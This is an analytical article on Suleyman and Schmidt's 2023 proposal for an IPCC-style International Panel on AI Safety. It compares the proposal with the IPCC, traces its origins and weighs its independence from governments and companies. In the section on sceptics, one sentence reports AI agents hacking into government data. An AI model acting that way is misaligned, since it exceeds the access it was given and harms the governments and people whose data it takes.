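# Suleyman and Schmidt's 2023 proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety

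## The October 2023 proposal, its authors and its background

Technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), published in the Financial Times on 19 October. Computer scientists and other researchers would have run the panel and regularly told governments what artificial intelligence could do, how fast it was improving and what risks it carried. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published climate science for governments. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out the panel's design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, published on 27 October on the website of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington.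 Governments never set up a panel under that name, though they later set up others that do some of the same work.

### The argument of the op-ed

Suleyman and Schmidt make their case in about 700 words, starting with the politics of that autumn. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had improved and spread so quickly over the previous year that AI safety had reached the top of politicians' agendas, but few people had workable suggestions about what to do. The two men found calls to "just regulate" and calls to press on equally simplistic. They also thought that measures one country took alone would have limited effect, because the technology is global.

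Suleyman and Schmidt's main argument is that before rushing into over-regulation, the world has to address lawmakers' "basic lack of understanding" of what AI is, how fast it is developing and where the largest risks lie. They write that politicians and the public need to know what they are regulating, and why. They thought no existing institution could provide this knowledge, so they proposed an independent body of experts to inform governments about the current state of AI and make evidence-based predictions. Like the IPCC, it would gather and evaluate others' findings. It would not do primary research or propose policy, which Suleyman and Schmidt expected would keep it inexpensive and free of conflicts of interest.

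Lawmakers' poor understanding of AI and AI's spread across borders together make a decent case for a shared source of facts, if governments will agree on rules more readily once they agree on the facts. Neither premise is enough alone. Each government could hire its own experts to make up for lawmakers' poor understanding, and AI's spread across borders is a reason for international rules but less obviously for an international report. The op-ed offers little support for the further assumption that agreeing on facts makes it easier to agree on rules, beyond the example of the IPCC. It also leaves open how long lawmakers should wait and whether they could write rules while the panel was still at work. Suleyman and Schmidt put the fact-finding first, but they were not against regulation, and they close by calling trust, knowledge, expertise and impartiality the foundations of sensible rules.

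### How the IPCC works

The proposal therefore depends heavily on the IPCC, which is a stranger institution than the op-ed suggests. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, whose representatives make the major decisions in plenary sessions. They also elect a Bureau, a smaller group that guides them on scientific and technical matters. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write each assessment. They do no new research, according to an IPCC factsheet (IPCC, 2024). They assess published studies and use a defined vocabulary to state how certain each finding is.

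A report goes through the following stages, which the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes in detail:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The governments then decide whether the report should go ahead, and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate authors. The Bureau picks from the lists, looking for a spread of disciplines, regions and gender, and for a mixture of newcomers and old hands.
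3. The authors write a first draft. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use reports from governments and industry if they check the quality themselves. Outside experts comment on the draft.
4. The authors write a second draft, along with a first version of the short summary for policymakers, and both experts and governments review the two together. Review editors see to it that the authors take account of every comment, and the IPCC eventually publishes the comments and the replies.
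5. The authors prepare final versions, and governments comment once more on the summary.
6. Government delegates meet in plenary and go through the summary line by line, with the authors present, until they agree on the text.

That last stage, line-by-line approval, applies only to the summary. Governments give the long report what the IPCC calls acceptance, which means they endorse the whole as a balanced account without debating its sentences. In a factsheet on how it approves reports, the IPCC (2024) defends the approval procedure as a dialogue between the people who will use a report and the people who wrote it, and it relies on the authors in the room to keep any change consistent with the science. After acceptance, the authors may still alter the long report to match the approved summary.

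This process is slow, partly because the IPCC's authors try to reach agreement by argument and do not vote. United Nations University puts the interval between assessments at five to seven years, and there have been six since 1988. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, an essay urging a large AI conference to learn from the IPCC, stresses that when the authors can't agree, they report the disagreement and uncertainty openly. Bommasani also quotes the panel's original 1988 brief, which asked for recommendations as well as a review of the science. The IPCC now calls its reports relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and this later, more restrained approach appealed to Suleyman and Schmidt.

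Governments exert control over the process well before the final plenary. De Pryck points out in *Governmental Approval* that by approving the outline, they define a report's mandate and suggest the questions it should answer. They also decide when reports are published. In October 2026 they met in Addis Ababa and failed, for the sixth time running, to agree when the three main reports of the current cycle should appear, although the drafting was well under way. Some wanted all three in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal in favour of publishing the reports on impacts and on mitigation after it. The delegates could not agree on a budget either.

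The op-ed describes only half of the IPCC. Suleyman and Schmidt present it as a hub that gathers the science, and write that an IPAIS would "work in the same way", with researchers in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats". In the IPCC, researchers write the reports, but government representatives make up the panel. Neither the op-ed nor the Carnegie summary mentions line-by-line approval. Suleyman and Schmidt promise a broad international membership but don't make clear whether the members would be states. They seem to have wanted something closer to the IPCC's teams of authors, without the governments above them.

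### Where the idea came from

Suleyman had published the core of the proposal two months earlier with a different co-author, the political scientist Ian Bremmer. Their essay, *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), appeared in Foreign Affairs on 16 August 2023. They argued that a handful of companies now held the kind of power over AI that states usually hold, and that governing it would take at least three new institutions, with the companies taking part. A scientific body modelled on the IPCC would establish the facts. An arrangement between the United States and China, drawing on arms control, would limit the spread of dangerous systems by monitoring things like advanced chips and data centres. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the board that monitors global finance, would respond to crises, with the authority to take an extremely dangerous model offline or direct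 national authorities to do so.

In the same month, Bremmer's consultancy, Eurasia Group, issued a one-page companion to the essay. *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) named the scientific body the Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence and proposed that the United Nations convene it. The essay had asked only for a "global imprimatur".

A good deal of the August wording turns up again in October:

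| | August essay and note | Op-ed, 19 October | Carnegie summary, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | "regularly evaluate the state of AI, impartially assess its risks and potential impacts" | "regularly and impartially evaluate the state of AI, its risks, potential impacts" | "regularly and independently evaluate the state of AI, its risks and potential impacts" |
| Looking ahead | "forecast scenarios" | "estimated timelines" | "estimated timelines for technological milestones" |
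| Remedies | "consider technical policy solutions to protect the global public interest" | "keep tabs on both technical and policy solutions" | the same words as the op-ed |
| Convener | the United Nations, in the Eurasia Group note | none | none |
| Institutions alongside it | an arms-control regime and a stability board | none | national safety institutes, an industry forum, voluntary measures |

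The essay and the op-ed also quote the same sentence from the IPCC's mandate, about regular assessments of the science, the risks and the options for dealing with them. The panel itself was therefore nearly unchanged, but most of what had surrounded it was gone. Neither October text includes the United Nations or the two institutions with some power to act. "Intergovernmental" became "International", and the word "Safety" narrowed the subject, which in August had ranged from lost jobs to autonomous weapons.

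The tone also changed. In August Bremmer and Suleyman wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe, and called voluntary pledges by companies "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation". In October Suleyman and Schmidt worried about too much regulation arriving too soon. The two positions can be reconciled, since Bremmer and Suleyman had also argued that effective policy is impossible while nobody agrees on what AI is or what harm it might do. Suleyman and Schmidt called the panel a "necessary, measured and above all achievable next step", which hints at why they asked for less. Perhaps they picked the part of the August plan that governments were least likely to refuse. Still, Suleyman had treated fact-finding as about a third of a programme in August, and someone who read only the October op-ed could easily take it for the whole.

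Bremmer and Suleyman were not the first to want an IPCC for AI either. In 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which, as United Nations University noted, they modelled on the climate panel. The mission statement that the Prime Minister of Canada published is rather different from an IPCC mandate. The panel was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", with innovation and economic growth among its guiding values. Two years later the plan had become the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* describes expert groups on topics such as the future of work and commercialisation, which shows how far the plan had moved from scientific assessment.

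The proposal closest to the IPAIS came in July 2023 from researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to build a scientific consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. They mentioned "several recent proposals" for such a body, but were less confident in the idea than Suleyman and Schmidt would be. The IPCC draws on a mature science, and they noted that one recent assessment had 234 authors and cited 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison, which left less to summarise and less to shield the experts from political pressure. They wanted a clear buffer between experts and policymakers, but saw a use for line-by-line approval if legitimacy mattered most. They thought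 the commission worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that it could build consensus effectively, and suggested that less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the pace of change.

On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the idea its most prominent political backing up to that point. In her annual address to the European Parliament, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), she praised the IPCC and called for a similar body for AI. She wanted it to cover benefits as well as risks and to include technology companies alongside scientists and independent experts.

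### Who signed what

Only Suleyman and Schmidt signed the op-ed. Suleyman was then chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up he had co-founded, and had earlier co-founded the research laboratory DeepMind. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and was its executive chairman when it bought DeepMind in 2014.

A wider group already stood behind them. PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change*, a news report on the op-ed, named three other contributors to the proposal and mentioned further "diplomats and business leaders". The copy of the article on Suleyman's own website credits only Schmidt. Those three signed the Carnegie summary eight days later, together with Bremmer and Philip Zelikow, which brought the number of authors to seven. The five new names were:

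- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the Supreme Court of California
- Ian Bremmer, founder and president of Eurasia Group and of GZERO Media
- Jason Matheny, president and chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat who had directed the 9/11 Commission
- Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Anthropic

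Two of the seven, Suleyman and Amodei, were running companies whose models the panel would assess. The Carnegie Endowment's president signed the proposal, but the institution did not adopt it. According to a notice under the Carnegie summary, the institution takes no positions on public policy and the views are the authors' own.

The proposal took ten weeks to reach its final form, from the essay of 16 August to the summary of 27 October. The British government was about to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that they were proposing the panel to support the discussions there and "to build towards a practical outcome". Their article appeared thirteen days before the summit and the summary five days before. The summary's closing paragraph still listed the funding, the governance structure and the support of other countries as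 matters for further discussion.

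## What the panel would do and how it would be organised

### The questions

Suleyman and Schmidt set out seven questions for the panel to answer: which models exist, what they can do, what their technical specifications are, what risks they carry, where they might be in three years, who is deploying what and where, and what the latest research suggests about the future.

These tasks call for different kinds of work. Someone has to keep the list of models current. Capabilities have to be tested, and assessing risks means judging what might happen once a model has those capabilities. Companies hold most of the specifications and deployment figures. The three-year forecast is probably the hardest task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, found little agreement among experts on whether progress up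 to 2030 would stall, continue or speed up. A panel in the same position could offer governments several scenarios, which is less than the "estimated timelines" in the op-ed.

Suleyman and Schmidt meant the panel to have a narrow scope, centred on a deep technical understanding of what models can do and how quickly they are improving. In the Carnegie summary, Suleyman and colleagues list "Focused" as one of seven design principles, limiting the panel to safety and security and leaving other research and policy issues to other bodies. The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues had outlined that July would have had a broader scope, including AI for sustainable development, the distribution of benefits and the effect of regulation on innovation.

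But some of the seven questions fit poorly within the narrow scope, since who deploys a model, and where, has little to do with its capabilities. Under both founding texts, the panel would also evaluate AI's "potential impacts", but neither text makes clear whether these include lost jobs, for example.

### The evidence

The panel was meant to rely on other people's research, which is harder in AI than in climate science. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that much important AI research is not peer reviewed, and that companies own much of the newest data. The panel would therefore have to vet many of its sources itself. Inside access doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic showed confidential material to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration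 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Suleyman and Schmidt accepted that full access would sometimes be impossible, and wanted the panel to compile all public information when it was.

The Carnegie summary includes tasks that could require the panel to do primary research, despite the rule against it. Suleyman and colleagues want the panel to use commonly agreed metrics and, where none exist, to "help produce them". Under another of their principles, it would advance new internationally recognised benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They also write of "assessing and validating" evidence, and validating a test result could mean reading the paper carefully or running the test again.

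The IPCC already does something similar. One of its task forces writes methods for counting greenhouse gas emissions, which countries then use to count their own. According to an IPCC (2018) leaflet, the task force aims to develop and refine these methods and the software that goes with them. The IPCC also maintains a database of emission factors, standard figures that countries can use in their estimates. An AI panel could likewise specify how to measure and report, for example, a model's skill at finding software flaws, and let others run the tests. Suleyman and Schmidt perhaps had this in mind when they wrote that the panel would shape "protocols and norms" for reporting on AI.

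The comparison is limited because a benchmark is more than a rule for counting. Someone has to invent the tasks, find people to attempt them and run the models, which is primary research in the ordinary sense. If the panel did all that, it would later have to assess results from its own tests, and Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to stay out of research to avoid conflicts of interest. The two texts are consistent if "help produce" means writing specifications, but not if it means building the tests.

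The first reading fits the rest of the summary better, since Suleyman and colleagues expected a network of national safety institutes to "perform research directly". They placed the panel alongside those institutes, voluntary and national measures, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in July 2023. The panel would spread validated research, identify questions that needed more research, and build a community of scientists. Suleyman and colleagues did not explain what the Forum would do for the panel, for example whether it would supply data or comment on drafts.

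The network of institutes did not exist when they wrote this. Governments agreed to launch one in May 2024, and the division of labour soon looked less clear. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents scientific consensus-building, which was to be the panel's job, as a particularly promising way for the institutes to cooperate. Pouget and colleagues considered the institutes as possible hosts for an international assessment and as intermediaries that could pass company data to scientists.

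### The people

Two of the Carnegie principles add to the op-ed's proposal that researchers run the panel, not diplomats or political appointees. Under "Global engagement", experts would come from around the world, so that responsible governments and companies everywhere would trust the research. Under "Science-led and expert-driven", the panel would pool knowledge from companies, universities, governments and civil society. The two texts are compatible, since a government scientist isn't necessarily a political appointee, but somebody would have to decide which government experts count as political appointees. Neither text specifies how many members the panel would have, how long they would serve or how seats would be balanced between regions.

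Suleyman and Schmidt also blur the IPCC's distinction between members, authors and staff, which affects their claim that the panel would be "cheap to run". The IPCC is cheap partly because volunteers write its reports. *Inside the IPCC*, a study of what it is like to be one of them, calls the budget of a report cycle small. Suleyman and Schmidt expected a narrow scope to keep their panel's costs low too. But they also wanted long-term monitoring, and volunteers who assemble for an occasional report would struggle to follow new models month by month. A permanent staff could do it but would cost more.

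### An illustration: from a test to a finding

The following hypothetical example illustrates how the panel might have assessed evidence. It uses the IPCC's rules on uncertainty, which the panel might not have adopted. Suppose the panel wanted to assess what current models can do. That question is far too broad to answer in one finding, so the panel narrows it to software and asks how long a task the best public model can complete.

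METR has a set of about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, each with a measured or estimated time that a human expert would need. A model typically attempts each task eight times. METR (2026) explained in March how it then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in March 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. For an 80% chance of success, the same curve gives only a little over an hour.

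The panel would next ask how far to trust the 12-hour estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and doesn't take the central figure literally. There are few very long tasks, and the human times for them are more often guesses. METR found that the estimate dropped to just over seven hours when publicly available tasks were excluded. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. An outside analyst who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the other direction, since accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

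The trend is more robust than the level. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he or she tried, although one possible bias remained untested. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and cautioned that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Both analyses are good checks on the statistics, but they aren't independent measurements because they start from METR's data.

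To put all this into words, the authors could turn to Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence. Where the numbers allow, they can state a probability in fixed terms, such as "very likely" for 90% or more. It would be tempting to turn METR's 95% interval straight into "very likely". But the interval leaves out errors in the human times, and in the IPCC's system a probability given on its own implies at least high confidence. A level of confidence is the safer choice here, and the finding might read:

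> *Illustrative finding.* In early 2026, the longest software task that the leading public model had an even chance of completing would take a human expert somewhere between 5 and 66 hours (medium confidence). This task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (high confidence). These figures do not apply to all other kinds of work.

The last sentence is there because METR (2026) warned in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Another group of authors might give the trend only medium confidence, since it is based on one organisation's tasks. The IPCC's rules leave room for that kind of judgement but require authors to publish a "traceable account" of how they reached it.

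### Reports and early warning

The finding would soon have been out of date. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

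Under both founding texts, the panel would evaluate AI "regularly", but neither gives an interval. A yearly report is already slow for some purposes. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the 50% horizon at just over two hours. Their report came out in February 2026, and by 5 March Cotra was citing 12 hours for a newer model. Bengio and colleagues described existing reviews, including their own, as static snapshots of a fast-moving field. In October 2025, they had tried to fill one gap between annual reports with an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Suleyman and Schmidt's panel would probably have needed a running record of models and test results as well as its formal assessments.

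Early warning would require even more speed. Suleyman and Schmidt promise it in a single phrase and don't say what would trigger a warning, who would issue it or who would receive it. Participants at a risk-modelling workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed the lack of an institution that collects incident reports, usage data and other signals and uses them to trigger reviews. They cited NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety, which grew out of companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. A panel that mainly read published research would learn of most incidents too late to warn anyone.

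### What governments would do with the findings

Suleyman and colleagues would give the panel no regulatory or policymaking authority, but they hope it would earn enough respect to inform national decisions and international coordination. Suleyman and Schmidt also say it would not propose policies, although a few sentences earlier they say it would "keep tabs on both technical and policy solutions".

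This second tension is easier to resolve than the one over research. Under the IPCC's own principles (IPCC, 1998), reports should be neutral on policy but may deal objectively with the facts that bear on particular policies. An AI panel could likewise report whether testing models before release catches dangerous behaviour, without telling governments to require such tests. Staying neutral would still take some effort, because choosing which solutions to follow, and what counts as success, already favours some policies over others. Suleyman and colleagues also write that the panel would "initially" be purely a fact-finding exercise, which leaves room for a larger role later, though they don't describe one.

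It is less clear who would have used the reports. The IPCC's principles direct part of its work to supporting the UN climate convention, so its findings inform treaty negotiations. The IPAIS had no comparable treaty process to inform. Governments could have used its findings to write domestic rules or prepare for summits, or ignored them.

### What neither text settles

Suleyman and colleagues left the panel's funding, international support and governance, which is a broad category, for further discussion, along with how to protect its credibility from politicisation and controversy.

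Neither text specifies who would appoint the experts. If governments chose them, the panel would be more like the IPCC than Suleyman and Schmidt seem to have wanted. A founding group could choose them instead, but other countries would then have reason to ask who had chosen the founders.

The proposal also doesn't specify a legal host for the panel. Pouget and colleagues later judged possible hosts for a similar report on competence, independence, robustness to political disputes and global inclusiveness, and found no perfect candidate. For instance, they rated the safety institutes weak on inclusiveness and were unsure whether the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was competent enough. The proposal includes no budget either, though it expresses the hope that costs will be low and funding stable.

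Finally, neither text explains how the panel would record disagreement. Under an IPCC rule, differing scientific views go into the report itself, and differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. Suleyman and colleagues ask for an "actionable scientific consensus" but have no such rule, although experts in the field disagree about many questions. Apparent agreement also needs some care, because groups of authors tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

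## Independence from governments and AI companies, and the objections

Governments and AI companies would both have had reasons to influence the panel's findings. Governments could try to pick the experts or argue over the wording of reports, while companies hold much of the evidence and could withhold it. Suleyman and Schmidt designed fairly strong protection against governments, though it would have somewhat reduced the panel's influence, and much weaker protection against companies.

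### Governments

The main safeguard in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* is that researchers, not diplomats, would run the panel. Under the heading "Minimizing entanglement with politics", Suleyman and colleagues also give the panel no regulatory power. This helps keep researchers in charge, since governments have less reason to fight over a body that can't bind them.

*The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) argues that the key problem with the IPCC is that government representatives make up the panel. This was probably a good design in the early years, the paper argues, but a public body somewhat outside political control could now take over. The IPCC could then be franker about policy and attract more top scholars. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted their panel to have roughly that independence from the start.

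Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, saw the same flaw as a reason to have no panel at all. In an opinion article for Fox News after the Bletchley summit, she wrote that the IPCC politicises science by letting countries' representatives craft its final reports, and that its summaries had been credibly accused of sensationalism. Suleyman and Schmidt had left that part of the IPCC out of their proposal, so her criticism would apply to the IPAIS only if governments gained influence another way, most likely through appointments, which the founders had not settled.

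Critics of the IPCC also disagree about whether politics makes its reports too alarming or too mild. Melugin thinks it makes them too alarming. Experts at the 2026 workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* said that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to influence from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports had tended to understate how fast the climate was changing. Pouget and colleagues also mention accusations that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Both sides could be right about different passages, since a report can include an extreme scenario and still understate likelihoods. Neither side offers much evidence, but both think that bargaining between governments distorts findings, which supports Suleyman and Schmidt's rule.

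Melugin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Schmidt assumes good faith from America's competitors. China is racing the United States for supremacy in AI, and the European Union has fined American technology companies billions of dollars, so she doubts that either would be impartial about American AI companies. Bad faith could do only limited damage on an advisory panel, because a Chinese or European expert could argue for slanted wording but couldn't fine anyone. Secrecy would probably be a bigger problem. Suleyman and colleagues want the panel to include experts from around the world and companies to share information with it "at a high level of detail". An American company might well refuse to show its newest model to a panel with Chinese members, and its government might forbid it to. Leaving China out wouldn't solve this, because Pouget and colleagues consider the participation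 of the leading AI countries an absolute minimum.

Pouget and colleagues also worry about the opposite problem from Melugin's, that a panel can keep governments too far away. They argue that scientific rigour isn't enough to make politicians accept a finding, and that involving them in the drafting helps a great deal. Bommasani likewise notes that the IPCC involves governments to secure their support. A government that had no hand in an IPAIS report could dismiss an inconvenient finding as just the opinion of computer scientists.

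The United Nations has a scientific committee on the effects of radiation in which governments play a lighter role. They supply its data, commission its reports and review drafts, but they don't approve the result. Pouget and colleagues think this would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, only 31 countries sit on the committee, and it avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of the technology.

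Pouget and colleagues propose two reports. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists write a broad account of AI's risks and benefits over several years. Independent academics would write a separate report at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI, and would have the final say over its text. Governments might endorse the questions it covers but do little more. The UN could formally request the independent report as evidence, and the two teams could share advisers, but the academics could publish without waiting for the UN. A good report can have an effect even without a formal link. As an example, they cite the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and the UN then used in its own work.

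The IPAIS closely resembles the independent report, so on this view Suleyman and Schmidt had proposed half of what was needed. If only one process were possible, though, Pouget and colleagues think a UN-led report would probably be the most viable.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to serve both aims with one body. Experts with no current ties to government or industry would draft an annual report, and a council of 40 states would vote on it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states. A few governments could therefore only record their objection to a sentence, whereas in the IPCC, where delegates work by consensus, they can hold it up. But the council would also have to approve the finished report by two-thirds, so any 14 states could block it,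 and they might get wording changed informally by threatening to do so. A version without the final vote would have suited the IPAIS well, because governments could have dissented in public while the experts kept control of the text.

### Companies

The industry that governments might regulate generates and controls the data on AI and is also a major funder of the research, as Joseph Bak-Coleman and his co-authors point out in *The risks of industry influence in tech research*. Climate scientists, by contrast, can get temperature records without going through oil companies. Even an AI panel with no company employees on it would therefore depend on companies. Participants in the 2026 workshop expected developers to put the same kind of pressure on an IPCC for AI as some governments put on the IPCC, because developers also have strong incentives to present risks as low.

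Suleyman and Schmidt wanted companies to share information voluntarily, at least at first. They thought the panel could help "even before legal mechanisms come into play", by giving companies a trusted body to report to and creating expectations about what they should share. Suleyman and colleagues add a promise to respect and protect corporate intellectual property. They list this promise under the heading "Impartial", although it is a bargain in which companies give the panel access in exchange for confidentiality.

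Suleyman and Schmidt proposed falling back on public information if a company refused. This would work well enough for listing models and recording published test scores, but much of the public evidence about a model comes from its developer. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found this weakness in the first report of the panel that the UN later set up. The panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on developers' evidence. A company might even benefit from refusing. If two companies found the same dangerous behaviour in their models and only one disclosed it, only that company would look bad in the report.

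Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) have a better answer in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, devised for licensed organisations that would check AI systems. An evaluator would report what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess because information was missing. A well-supported finding of insufficient evidence would be a valid result, so a company couldn't improve its record by withholding information. The IPAIS could have done much the same without legal power, by naming companies that declined to answer and the questions they had declined. Kalkar and colleagues also want an arbitration authority to make binding decisions when a company objects to a request, but the IPAIS would have needed legislation for that.

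*Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (Bak-Coleman, Mickens and Tufekci, May 2023) had proposed a panel that would help bring about such legislation. The panel would be intergovernmental and represent the interests of UN member states. It would identify where companies disclosed too little to be informative, and encourage regulators to require more openness and auditing. Government involvement is an advantage in this design because governments can compel disclosure and scientists can't. Suleyman and Schmidt gave up some of that leverage by excluding diplomats, although their researchers could still have told governments where companies' disclosures fell short.

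Voluntary access had much the same limits three years later. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which either invite evaluators in or pay them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories with "employee-like" privileges, but tensions soon arose over what the evaluators could publish. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

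A trusted intermediary between companies and scientists might make companies more willing to share information. Pouget and colleagues describe an organisation that would receive data such as test results and deployment statistics from companies. It would filter, combine and anonymise the sensitive parts before passing them to scientists, with clear guidelines for their use. Participants in the 2026 workshop wanted such an organisation to be independent of both government and industry. They also suggested releasing general insights widely but keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies, and creating safe harbours, which would legally protect a company that reports a danger before a fix exists.

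Anonymity would be hard to achieve with so few leading companies. If four of them contributed to an average, each could use its own figure to work out the average of the other three. Heavily combined figures would also be little help with some of the op-ed's questions, such as who is deploying which model and where. The arrangement is better suited to incident reports, where scientists mainly need to know what went wrong and often don't need the company's name. Only governments could provide the legal protection, so this remedy also depends partly on them.

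Two of the Carnegie summary's seven authors ran AI companies, which raises doubts about the design. Several of its features would suit such a company: voluntary disclosure, protection for trade secrets, no power to regulate, and a scope limited to safety and security, which seems to leave out competition between companies. Each can also be justified on other grounds. The IPCC doesn't prescribe policy either, and no company would share secrets with a panel that leaked them. The design alone therefore can't show whether self-interest shaped it, and people who run AI companies know better than most what evidence exists. It matters more whether they would have had any influence over the panel once it was running. Suleyman and colleagues want the panel to draw on experts from the private sector and to keep its analyses free of "commercial bias", but they propose no rule on conflicts of interest.

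Others have since proposed rules on conflicts of interest. Morse and colleagues would exclude current company employees and well-paid consultants, but not former employees, from the main expert committee. Companies would contribute through a separate advisory council. Kalkar and colleagues support requiring evaluators to stand aside if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company they are evaluating. Tucker and colleagues want every panel member to publish a declaration of interests and a standing committee to manage conflicts. The IPCC has such a committee but keeps individual declarations confidential.

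The source of the panel's money would matter as much as these rules. Suleyman and colleagues ask for a stable funding base that allows "complete analytic independence" but don't name a funder. Companies could easily provide the money but would be the worst choice. Government money could bring back the influence that the ban on diplomats was meant to keep out. Even a charitable fund may owe its wealth to the technology industry, as Tucker and colleagues note about one of the UN panel's donors. They recommend pooling contributions so that no single government's support is tied to a particular piece of work. Multi-year contributions pooled from many governments were probably the best option for the IPAIS too.

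### Experts, sceptics and the public

A panel independent of governments and companies could still be wrong, or closed to outsiders. In *AI hysteria is out of control*, published in the online magazine Spiked the week after the op-ed appeared, Norman Lewis accepted that politicians need to know what they are regulating. But he thought that experts were the main source of alarm about AI, and that a panel would give their fears official standing and move the debate out of public view into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies".

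Lewis dismissed the idea of AI acting on the world without supervision as remote, but by 2026 Kalkar and colleagues could point to AI agents that had hacked into government data. A panel that had warned about such agents in 2023 would have been right. This shows the danger of treating warnings as hysteria, though it doesn't prove that experts are right about human extinction, which was Lewis's main target.

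James Broughel, a senior fellow at CEI, made a related argument after Schmidt used a forum in Washington to renew his call for a panel. In CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, Broughel argued that official statements from bodies like the IPCC encourage groupthink, press scientists to conform and marginalise sceptics. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. He concluded that an IPCC for AI would be a "historic mistake".

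People with quite different politics share the worry about groupthink. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for presenting a smooth consensus, with only a note that no member endorses every point. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning about an ideological "monoculture" among evaluators, many of whom move in the same social circles as AI company staff and think about risk in similar ways. Rules about shareholdings wouldn't address that. Recruiting people who disagree and publishing their disagreements would help more, and Morse and colleagues propose that the report include all credible positions. This is feasible even under time pressure. When the interim version of the first international report on advanced AI appeared in 2024, the Irish representative recorded a dissent that its tone was too negative. Broughel's argument is a better reason to have rules like these than to have no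 panel, since experts can also fall into groupthink without one.

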